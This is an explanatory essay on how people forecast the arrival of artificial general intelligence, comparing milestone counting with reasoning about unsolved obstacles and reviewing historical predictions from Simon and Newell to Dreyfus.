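# Forecasting when artificial general intelligence arrives: counting milestones and identifying what remains unsolved

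## Two ways of estimating the distance to general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Forecasts of its arrival range from "it is already here" to the 2050s or later, even among people looking at the same systems. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI, and much of the rest comes from two different ways of estimating how much progress is still needed.

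Milestone counting starts with a list of specific abilities or results whose achievement can be dated, such as a machine's first win in a given contest. The forecaster looks at how many of these milestones AI has reached, how many are left and how fast it is reaching them. On the hard-remaining-problem view, the arrival date of general AI depends on one or a few unsolved problems, so progress on other problems is weak evidence about that date.

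Most forecasters combine the two methods. Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, brought his estimate forward to 2028 or 2029 in October 2026, partly because of progress in agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks and use tools), according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In April he had named continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems. Tom's Guide still listed all three as open in October, so he apparently changed his estimate because of the pace of progress rather than because any of them had been solved.

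### One system seen two ways

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. They are then trained further to answer questions, write code and use tools. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. During a task, the model can also use its context window, which holds a limited amount of text, such as instructions, documents and its own earlier output. Information that is in neither the weights nor the context window does not affect what the model does next unless other software puts it back into the context window.

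People who forecast general AI by counting milestones look at scores like those of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. (OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi noted in his newsletter *AI #195* in November.) A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, and it saturates when the best systems score near the maximum. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps its reasoning state between requests. Its scores are lower for computer use and longer agent tasks, at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

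Those figures appear in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society wrote it because Huang, who then ran the largest maker of AI chips, had declared that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said he personally thought "we're there". Neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 warns that saturating its benchmark does not prove that a system is AGI.

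A new bookkeeper is not much use in her first week but is much more useful by her sixth month, because she has learned which clients pay late and how the firm likes its accounts. A language model's weights don't change over those six months. It can keep notes and reread them, but it doesn't get better at the job the way she does. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, argued in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) that this gap might prove harder to close than researchers expect, and that it could leave us with extremely capable AIs that never quite cover what human jobs require.

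The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model, and changing what it carries forward between steps raised its score by 37 points. This could be evidence for the obstacle, because carrying information forward matters so much, or against it, because software around the model could solve the problem. This workaround is evidently enough for a short game, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would be enough for six months of bookkeeping.

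### The best short case for each

The strongest argument for milestone counting is that AI systems have already overcome many supposed obstacles to AGI, meaning missing abilities or unsolved research problems, often much sooner than sceptics expected. Many of the milestones now counted were once named as obstacles. A forecaster who expects this pattern to continue doesn't need to know how the next obstacle will be overcome. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued this way in 2024. He said that eyeballing the rate of improvement suggested 2026 or 2027, perhaps with a mild delay, and that "truly convincing blockers" were running out.

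Informed people do sometimes change their minds very fast. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later, as Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recounts. (That reversal was about how useful agents are to programmers. It doesn't by itself give a date for AGI.)

The opposing argument is that abilities within a job don't simply add up. If a job needs ten abilities and a system is superhuman at nine of them, an employer still can't hand over the job. The tenth is a bottleneck, which limits the whole system however good its other abilities are. Solving it may depend on a research idea that nobody has had yet, and progress on the other nine can't be used to predict when someone will have it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review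 for the American research organisation RAND, points out that a system ahead of people in 80 percent of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent.

Both arguments featured in a public dispute in November 2026. Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi in *AI #196*. Elon Musk concluded that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours.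 Other users replied that the teenager had 17 years of training first and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

Those replies weaken LeCun's example more than his argument. He argues that machines need vastly more data than people to learn something new, and one proof, however hard, is little evidence for or against that.

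### Speed and distance

Steve Newman, a software engineer, thinks that people who argue about how fast AI is progressing overlook how far it has to go. In *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay published in Second Thoughts in about late 2024, he agrees that progress is astonishingly fast but concludes that AGI is not near. He compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific Ocean rather than a lake. Estimating the time to AGI requires both the distance and the speed, and a record of passed tests gives, at best, the speed.

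The same record of passed tests can fit very different arrival dates, depending on how much of what AGI requires the tests cover. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems pass 90 of the 100 tests on a list and gain 10 a year. If the list covers everything AGI requires, one year is left. If it covers only a third, and systems can do nothing yet in the other two thirds, 210 items are left, which would take 21 years at the same pace.

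Milestone counters can reasonably reply that the pace is not constant. If the yearly gain doubles each year (10, then 20, then 40), the 210 items take about four and a half years, and 420 items take only about one year more. Under exponential progress, then, a forecaster can badly misjudge the distance and still be only slightly wrong about the date. This holds only if the unlisted items yield to the same kind of progress. If one of them requires a new idea, doubling the speed of progress on all the others might not help (unless AI systems get good enough at research to find the idea themselves, which Newman thought conceivable but doubted).

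Newman expects many unlisted items mainly because people test AI on what is easy to score, such as passing the bar exam, rather than on practising law. Easily scored tasks need little outside context, have clear right answers, and are also the easiest to train a model on. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win every event until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent, worked with a teammate or reacted to anything unplanned.

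*The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023) adds that the full size of some problems becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. Researchers once assumed that a machine would have to think to play chess, until a working chess program showed otherwise. Because more work remains than expected, estimates that extrapolate from current abilities come out too optimistic.

Newman's examples of things AI couldn't do in 2024 include managing a room of third-graders, fixing an underperforming team and reminiscing with an old friend. One reader objected that most of these are matters of access and permission, and that a model given the team's email and chat history might do fine. Newman's best example of a missing piece is long chains of reasoning, which he notes required a new training method rather than bigger models. That supports his claim that breakthroughs are necessary, but it also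 shows that they can come quickly. OpenAI introduced the method with its model o1 within about 18 months of GPT-4, which lacked it.

Parts of his map are also out of date. In 2023 he wrote that language models had succeeded only at tasks without context that a qualified person could finish in minutes. In November 2026 Mollick gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an open-ended assignment to find an unsolved question in entrepreneurship research, get the data and write the paper. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes the result as months of human work that took under an hour of his own time. The paper was 182 pages long because the model answered every critique with a new analysis and never cut anything, and no human has fully checked it. In another project the model built a course website that was accurate but joyless, and it did not detect the problem.

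Mollick says the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. This is close to Newman's prediction that the real weaknesses would become visible only once models were doing astonishing things. The evidence comes from one person's trials, though, and someone who counts milestones could fairly answer that "never cuts anything" is a much smaller obstacle than "can't do research".

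In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam more recently defends Newman's worry about easy-to-score tasks, using internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply.

### Where the finish line is

Estimates also depend on how AGI is defined, and forecasters have not agreed on a definition. RAND (2025), in a paper with the Centre for Future Generations, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and finds it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. Mollick's definition requires AI to match most experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer, which excludes most actual jobs. He says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition.

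Surveys of AI researchers set the bar higher. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two sound nearly equivalent, yet in a 2023 survey the median forecasts for them were 69 years apart. (The median forecast is the year that half the forecasts, or half of one forecast's probability, falls on or before.)

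Others think AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. By that distinction, AGI arrived with language models. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term early, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to consume the entire internet to learn. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports both positions. Someone who holds Bach's standard might not change their forecast even if AI systems saturated every benchmark.

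The event being forecast is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### Why the forecasts are hard to check

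Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the review by Sarma and colleagues, while the human researchers directed the work, revised the text and checked the references. The researchers report correcting invented citations and inconsistent terminology. Some inconsistencies in terminology may remain, since the review defines HLMI in one place as outperforming people at every task and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical human. That difference matters a lot for a forecast, so it's worth checking the exact wording in the original surveys. The review's account of why AGI forecasts are hard to validate doesn't depend on which definition is used.

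Forecasters normally earn trust by making many predictions that can be checked against outcomes. AGI is a single event that has not happened or, if Huang is right, happened without an agreed test to confirm it, so no forecast of its date has been scored. Some forecasters have good records on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will pass 90% on a given benchmark by a given year, but those records may not predict accuracy on a vague question about an event decades away. AI researchers know the field but mostly lack training in forecasting, while skilled generalist forecasters usually know less about AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whose forecasts to weight more.

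Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. When MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and later models scored so close together in the high 80s that the test could barely distinguish them. Some of the gain may reflect exposure to the test in training rather than ability. In one experiment, GPT-4 correctly guessed answer options that researchers had removed from MMLU questions 57% of the time. Benchmarks can also lack independence from the companies whose models they test. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and the contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's results. This doesn't show that OpenAI misused the access, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust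 the score.

Sarma and colleagues still rate the growth in computing power and the general shift towards earlier dates as robust signals, but they rate forecasts of any specific year as weak. The shift is perhaps less robust than it looks. Surveys, prediction markets and quantitative models all moved in the same direction, but Sarma and colleagues concede in their review that forecasters and AI laboratories share social circles and incentives, so their errors could be correlated.

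## What each way of reasoning assumes

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival date yet, but anyone can write out the arithmetic behind one and see which inputs move the answer. For milestone counting, the arithmetic is a single division:

years left = milestones left ÷ milestones reached per year

Suppose a forecaster lists ten milestones, and AI has reached six of them in 12 years. At that rate of one every two years, the other four should take eight more years. Each milestone the forecaster has overlooked adds two years, so if there are ten of those, the remaining 14 should take 28 years.

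The items also have to be of comparable size. People usually solve the easier problems first, so the items left on a list are probably harder than the ones already crossed off. If each of the remaining four takes three times as long as the average so far, the wait is 24 years instead of eight, even with a complete list. (Treating an early success as a fixed share of the whole distance is an old mistake in AI, often called the first-step fallacy.)

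Finally, milestone counting assumes a steady rate. A forecaster who expects acceleration can use a rising rate instead, but six events are too few to estimate any rate precisely. If milestones arrive at random around a constant average, six arrivals in 12 years are compatible, at the 95% level, with anything from one every five and a half years to slightly more than one a year. The last four would then take between about 4 and 22 years on average. Some of these errors may well cancel, since the remaining milestones may be harder but more people with better computers are working on them, although the formula gives no reason to expect this.

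### Asking experts for the fraction

The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), found a way to do the sum without a list. He had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and a conference in 2012 prompted him to ask how far the field had come in 20 years, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human-level abilities. He guessed 5–10% of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. If *f* is the fraction covered in 20 years, the formula becomes:

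years left = 20 × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f*

An answer of 10% gives 180 more years, and an answer of 5% gives 380. Hanson concluded more loosely that it would take at least a century, and maybe a great many centuries, at current rates of progress.

Hanson kept asking experts until 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing and Wendy Hall less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet many conditions at once, as in timetabling) had passed human ability before the 20 years began. Hanson asked about each field as people understood it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can redefine a field to fit its successes.

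AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, turned about 15 of these answers into dates. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020. That figure rests on the big assumption that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If AGI requires every subfield to reach human level, the relevant answer is the slowest one. It came from Thore Husfeldt, who estimated under 0.5% progress in 20 years on explanations that people can understand. At that pace, AGI would take nearly 4,000 years. If a handful of fast subfields is enough, the wait could be very short.

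In 2016 AI Impacts put the same kind of question to a larger sample of machine learning researchers, but asked about each person's own time in their subfield rather than Hanson's 20 years. The results were very different. The 107 usable answers imply a median of 36 years from 2020. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield imply 24 years, and those from researchers with at least 20 years imply 142, although that group had only eight people. AI Impacts suggests that veterans' answers may imply later dates because most of the progress was recent, so a short career covers only the fast part. Newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen.

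Hanson's own sample partly supports the first explanation. When AI Impacts first summarised his survey in *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one respondent had noticed acceleration. By the end, four of the nine who gave a view had noticed it. All four spoke to Hanson in 2014 or later, and three of them dated the acceleration to the previous five years or less. So the steady rate was apparently going out of date while he was still collecting answers. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield was speeding up.

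A more basic objection is that "current rates of progress" include growth in computing power that could not continue for centuries. The computing power available to AI researchers grew very roughly a thousandfold over the 20 years that Hanson first asked about. Another 372 years at that rate would mean 18 or 19 more thousandfold increases, a factor of about 10^56. That is far beyond physical limits and vastly more computation than evolution needed to produce people. So either computing power was never the main input to progress, or an expert's percentages don't measure progress in equal units.

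Percentages of progress can be very misleading when the underlying quantity grows exponentially. Savings that grow by 10% a year take about 24 years to go from a tenth of a target to the whole of it, however many decades the first tenth took. Evolution may be similar. Most experts would probably judge an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities to be much less than 90% of the way to human level, yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce people. Someone who thinks AGI requires a new idea rather than more computing power can accept all of this and still expect a long wait.

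Cardie's answer is the easiest to check against what has happened since. Progress of 20% in the 20 years to 2013 implies human-level language processing in about 2093, which already looks far too late for the field as it stood in 1993. Aaron Dollar's answer for robotic grasping, less than 1%, has probably proved more accurate.

Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that researchers who were asked directly for a date put human-level AI only 30 or 40 years away, which is hard to reconcile with progress of 5% every 20 years. She suggested that Hanson's small sample may have come from slow subfields, or that his conversational method may have drawn out answers like his own. She also suggested that people asked for a completion date tend to be overoptimistic, and that asking about past progress may correct for this. The 2016 survey strengthens the first explanation,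 because the direct question and the progress fractions both gave a median of 36 years from 2020. But AI Impacts adds that other ways of asking for a date gave less consistent answers, so the exact match may be partly luck.

### Estimating from the obstacles

A forecaster who takes the hard-remaining-problem view can ignore the tally of milestones. They need a list of unsolved problems and a guess at how long each will take. They also need a view on how the problems relate to one another, which people often leave unstated.

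Suppose four open problems each have an exponentially distributed solution time that averages five years. "Exponentially distributed" means that an unsolved problem always has the same chance of being solved in the coming year, about 18%, no matter how long researchers have worked on it. If work on each problem can start only after the previous one is solved, solving all four takes an average of 20 years.

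If separate groups work on all four problems at once, the average wait until all are solved is about 10.4 years. With four problems open, the first solution takes an average of 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 years. The next takes another 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67 years on average, the third 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, and the last the full five, which is almost half of the total wait. If a single discovery solves all four, the average wait is five years.

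| How the four problems relate | Average wait | All solved within 5 years | All solved within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved one after another | 20 years | 2% | 14% |
| Worked on in parallel | 10.4 years | 16% | 56% |
| One discovery solves all four | 5 years | 63% | 86% |

So two forecasters can agree on the obstacles and on how hard each one is, yet differ by a factor of four in the average wait they predict and by a factor of about 30 in the chance they give AGI of arriving within five years. Much of the apparent disagreement about how hard the problems are could be disagreement about which row of the table is right.

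How much an incomplete list matters also depends on how the problems are related. If four more problems turn up, the average wait doubles from 20 to 40 years when they have to be solved in order. It rises only from 10.4 to 13.6 years when they can be worked on in parallel, and it doesn't change if one discovery solves them all.

A typical sceptic lists six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. These may not be separate problems. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, had to imitate 971,000 human games before it could improve by playing against itself. That could count as a failure of data efficiency or of hierarchical planning. A system that learned a new situation from two or three examples would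 also generalise better and would probably be more reliable, since many errors happen in unfamiliar cases.

One argument for a fixed order is that continual learning may not be very useful until someone solves data efficiency. A system that kept learning at work but needed 500 demonstrations where a person needs five would be very hard to train. Researchers could still work on both problems at the same time, though, which weakens the argument.

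Many prominent sceptics seem to think that current AI lacks one thing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who have left the leading AI companies to look for alternatives to large language models. Some blame the models' structure and others the way companies train them, but they are all convinced that human minds have some basic ingredient that training on text can't recreate. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, says the field is back in an "age of research", after several years in which making models bigger was enough.

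Even if one ingredient is missing, the wait may not be long. In the table above, the wait is shortest when there is a single obstacle and overcoming it solves everything. A sceptic who argues for a late date on these grounds has to show why this particular discovery will take much longer than five years. The five-year figure is invented, but nobody has a measured one, because there are no records of how long it takes to solve a problem that is still unsolved.

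### Multiplying the steps

Another way to use a list of requirements is to fix a date, estimate the probability that each requirement will be met by then, and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this with ten steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. By transformative AGI they mean, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they put at $25 an hour.

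| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
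| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Nearly all of the pessimism comes from the technical half of the table. The first five steps multiply to about 1% and the last five to 38%, so a world with no wars, pandemics or regulation would still have only a 1% chance. The estimate also depends heavily on the definition of transformative AGI, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say excludes even an expensive superhuman AGI, or a cheap but uneven one. They put the chance that the algorithms will exist by 2043 at 60%, so a reader who cares only about the algorithms could use that figure instead of the overall 0.4%. They expect much higher odds for transformative AGI after 2043.

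The usual reply is that this commits the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver named six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's numbers, his chance should then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

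Arbital grants that a low figure may have been reasonable in August, but Silver misjudged the later stages. If Trump survived the first four, he was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver's model allowed for, so Silver should have put his chances at the fifth and sixth well above even. People find it hard to make this adjustment for an imagined case, even when they know the probabilities have to be conditional. The list can also include stages that turn out to be optional. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, which was supposed to be the sixth.

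If ten steps are independent and each has a 60% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6%. If success in the first five would be good evidence that conditions favour AGI, and so would raise the chance for each of the last five to 90%, the overall chance is 4.6%, more than seven times as high. Whatever makes the early steps succeed also helps with the later ones, which is a milder version of one discovery solving several problems at once.

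People's reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes things worse. The dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* imagines a claim whose correct probability is 90%, which an opponent splits into 24 smaller claims that must all be true. Each would need a probability of about 99.6% for the total to come to 90%. Someone who gives each claim 95%, thinking that already sounds confident, ends up at 29%. The person accused of the fallacy in the dialogue is a pessimist about AI safety who has criticised it elsewhere, so people who expect AGI late aren't the only ones who can commit it.

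Multiplication is still valid here, because the probability that A, B and C all happen is exactly the probability of A, times that of B given A, times that of C given A and B. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also anticipated the objection. They admit that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they ask whether they have missed alternative routes or used unconditional numbers. They say that they kept the steps generic and adjusted the probabilities, for instance by assuming that a world on track for transformative AGI builds chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. Some of their other adjustments lowered the odds, because they raised the risks of war and regulation in such a world.

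One critic argued that they still had not adjusted some steps enough. The war estimate depends heavily on Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips today, but Taiwan would matter less in a world that had massively expanded chip production. One of the pair called this a great criticism and said their number was perhaps too high. The critic also pointed out that the list includes five events that could derail progress but none that could speed it up, such as a race between governments or an expensive early AGI that makes key discoveries itself. Giving three such accelerating events a 5% chance each would raise the total from 0.4% to about 14%. The reply was that including them would be very reasonable.

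I think a careful reader would say that 14% is too high, because it assumes any one of the three events can make up for every technical step that failed.

 

The stronger objection is that the technical steps look like parts of one trend. Better algorithms would make learning faster, running costs lower and robots easier to control. If the probability of getting the algorithms stays at 60%, but each of the other four technical steps rises to 80% once the algorithms exist, the overall probability is about 9%, with every other number unchanged. The steps can also substitute for one another, since very efficient algorithms would reduce the need for new chip factories. So 0.4% is probably much too low even on this demanding definition, though getting far above 10% requires quite optimistic inputs.

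The opposite error, overestimating the chance of AGI, is just as easy to make. Someone who lists ten routes to AGI, gives each a 10% chance and treats them as independent gets a 65% chance that at least one works. If the routes all fail for the same reason, the true figure could be close to 10%.

### When nobody knows the list

All of these estimates depend on a list of what is missing, or at least a sense of its length, and there may be obstacles that no one has noticed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that this ignorance is a reason to expect later dates. If progress isn't especially lumpy and nobody knows how much research is left, he thinks there is good reason to believe the field is more than five years from the end.

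In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) starts from similar ignorance but gets much earlier dates. He is answering people who say AGI is too far off to worry about because large language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm (a new basic approach to building AI) is needed. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how big a change it would have to be.

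He pictures the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning (training networks with many layers) from about 2010, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from 2017. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks because the brain is one. LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, so in his view the field has to go back only to the 2017 branch. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of language models, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

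Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that says something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The last advance as big as the transformer came nine years ago, so the next should take about nine more. For an advance as big as deep learning, the wait is 16 years. He then gives a 25% chance that the new paradigm arrives within three years if it is as big as the transformer, or within five if it is as big as deep learning. Many people who think language models alone will lead to AGI expect it about that soon.

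These figures fit a common form of the rule, in which the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*), where *a* is the number of years since the last such advance. With *a* = 9, there is a 25% chance of waiting less than three years, a 50% chance of waiting less than nine, and a 25% chance of waiting more than 27. For an advance as big as deep learning, the formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 48 years. Alexander doesn't mention these longer waits. His argument works well against someone who is sure that AGI is far away, but it doesn't justify confidence that AGI is near.

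Alexander would probably call those late dates too pessimistic. He regards Lindy's Law as a useful upper bound because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, and AI systems may soon add to that number. He also expects little delay between discovery and use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and a new paradigm could use the computers they already have.

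The choice of starting date matters more than any of this. If we start from the first neural networks, about 70 years ago, the same formula gives a median of 70 more years and a 25% chance within about 23. Alexander starts later because of his family tree, so the estimate depends on his judgement that AGI will branch off from something recent. In effect, he is treating the obstacle as a milestone again and counting how often milestones of that size occur.

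His calculation also covers only one new paradigm. If AGI needs two advances as big as the transformer, and researchers can pursue both independently, the chance of having both within three years is about 6%, compared with 25% for one. If the second depends on the first, the chance of having both is even lower.

Alexander has another argument that doesn't rely on Lindy's Law. In the past, he says, new paradigms let scaling continue after old ones stopped turning extra computing power into better results. Language models still improve with scale, so the leading companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, and then progress to resume where it left off. On this view, the best forecast extrapolates from current scaling, even if language models never become AGI.

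This is somewhat at odds with the Lindy estimate. If the big companies won't look seriously for a new paradigm until they need one, the chance of finding one in the next three years should be lower than the historical rate implies, although the researchers who have left to search for one partly offset this. The "few months" also depend on a workable proposal already existing. Deep learning is a poor precedent, since on Alexander's timeline 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, and modern deep learning. Much of that wait may have been for faster computers, which the companies now have, but someone who thinks the missing piece is an idea will expect the computers to help much less.

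## Early predictions, from computer chess to self-driving cars

People have been making both kinds of estimate since the 1950s, which is long enough to compare some of them with what happened.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the AI pioneers Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that four things would happen within ten years. The text was a banquet speech that Simon had given to operations researchers in November 1957, so the deadline was November 1967.

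| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though his title wasn't at stake |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Arguably 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
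| Most theories in psychology take the form of programs, or of qualitative statements about programs | Never, on a literal reading |

Chess took 40 years instead of the predicted ten. When the theorem prediction came true depends on how strictly one reads "discovers", because people had posed the Robbins conjecture and a program only proved it. The same caveat would apply to a program that proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859. In 1997, a concert audience believed that a piece written by the composer David Cope's program was by Bach, but the music prediction was about critics.

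Simon and Newell supported their forecast with a few milestones. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their evidence. One program had learned to tell two written characters apart, and their own program could find proofs in logic. Other programs designed small electric motors, played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and composed music in the style of Palestrina. Simon and Newell admitted that successful examples were scarce, but they thought research was moving fast enough to justify the forecast. They also expected machines to handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". In 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*.

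A distinction in the speech may help explain what went wrong. Simon and Newell divided problems into well-structured ones, which computers could already solve, and ill-structured ones, which they said made up most of an executive's important decisions. A problem could be ill-structured because it involved words rather than numbers, because its goal was vague, or because nobody had a practical method for computing the answer. Chess and theorem-proving are hard only for the last reason, since their rules and goals are clear. Success at them was therefore weak evidence that computers could judge a school system, one of Simon and Newell's examples of a problem with a vague goal.

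The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. In their reply, *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarised his view of the predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that, in an equivalent position, he would make them again. He was right that a computer would become the strongest chess player, which many people had doubted, but his date was 30 years too early.

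### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reviewed the field when the ten years were nearly up. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that every branch had dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. Simon and Newell's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. The builder of a program that proved geometry theorems expected machines to be proving interesting results in number theory by 1963, but they were not doing so by then. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, with little success. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on translation, explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the "few" left were very hard.

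Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he took from Bar-Hillel. An early success is a step towards a goal only if the same route leads all the way there. Someone who climbs a hill gets higher, but that doesn't assure them of reaching the sky if they keep going. People who forecast AGI by counting milestones make this mistake when they assume that completing their list will result in AGI.

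This is a good reason to distrust an early date, but not to believe in a late one. Dreyfus did believe he had found the obstacles. He argued that people can keep countless possibly relevant facts at the edge of attention, tell the essential from the incidental, and tolerate ambiguity until they need to resolve it. He thought digital computers couldn't do any of these things. He expected them to manage rote association and simple formal games such as checkers, but to make only slight progress on chess and Go, and none on understanding language in context or recognising varied and distorted patterns. For those, he said, researchers would need an entirely different kind of computer, and the only existing prototype was the human brain.

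Dreyfus's claims about specific tasks have aged badly. Papert (1968), another MIT researcher, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which describes how Dreyfus lost soundly to a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and he protested that this was a statement of fact at the time, not a prediction. Papert also ridicules his view that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play table tennis. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against human players. Dreyfus was most wrong about translation and pattern recognition, which ordinary digital computers now do well.

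Dreyfus was apparently right that the methods of 1965 would fail at those two tasks. The programs that eventually succeeded learned from examples, and nobody had to write explicit rules for language or vision. But he wrongly blamed the computer. Papert complained at the time that when one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem was unsolvable, without asking whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. People who name an obstacle today can make the same mistake, because the failure of current methods doesn't show much about how long it will take to find ones that work.

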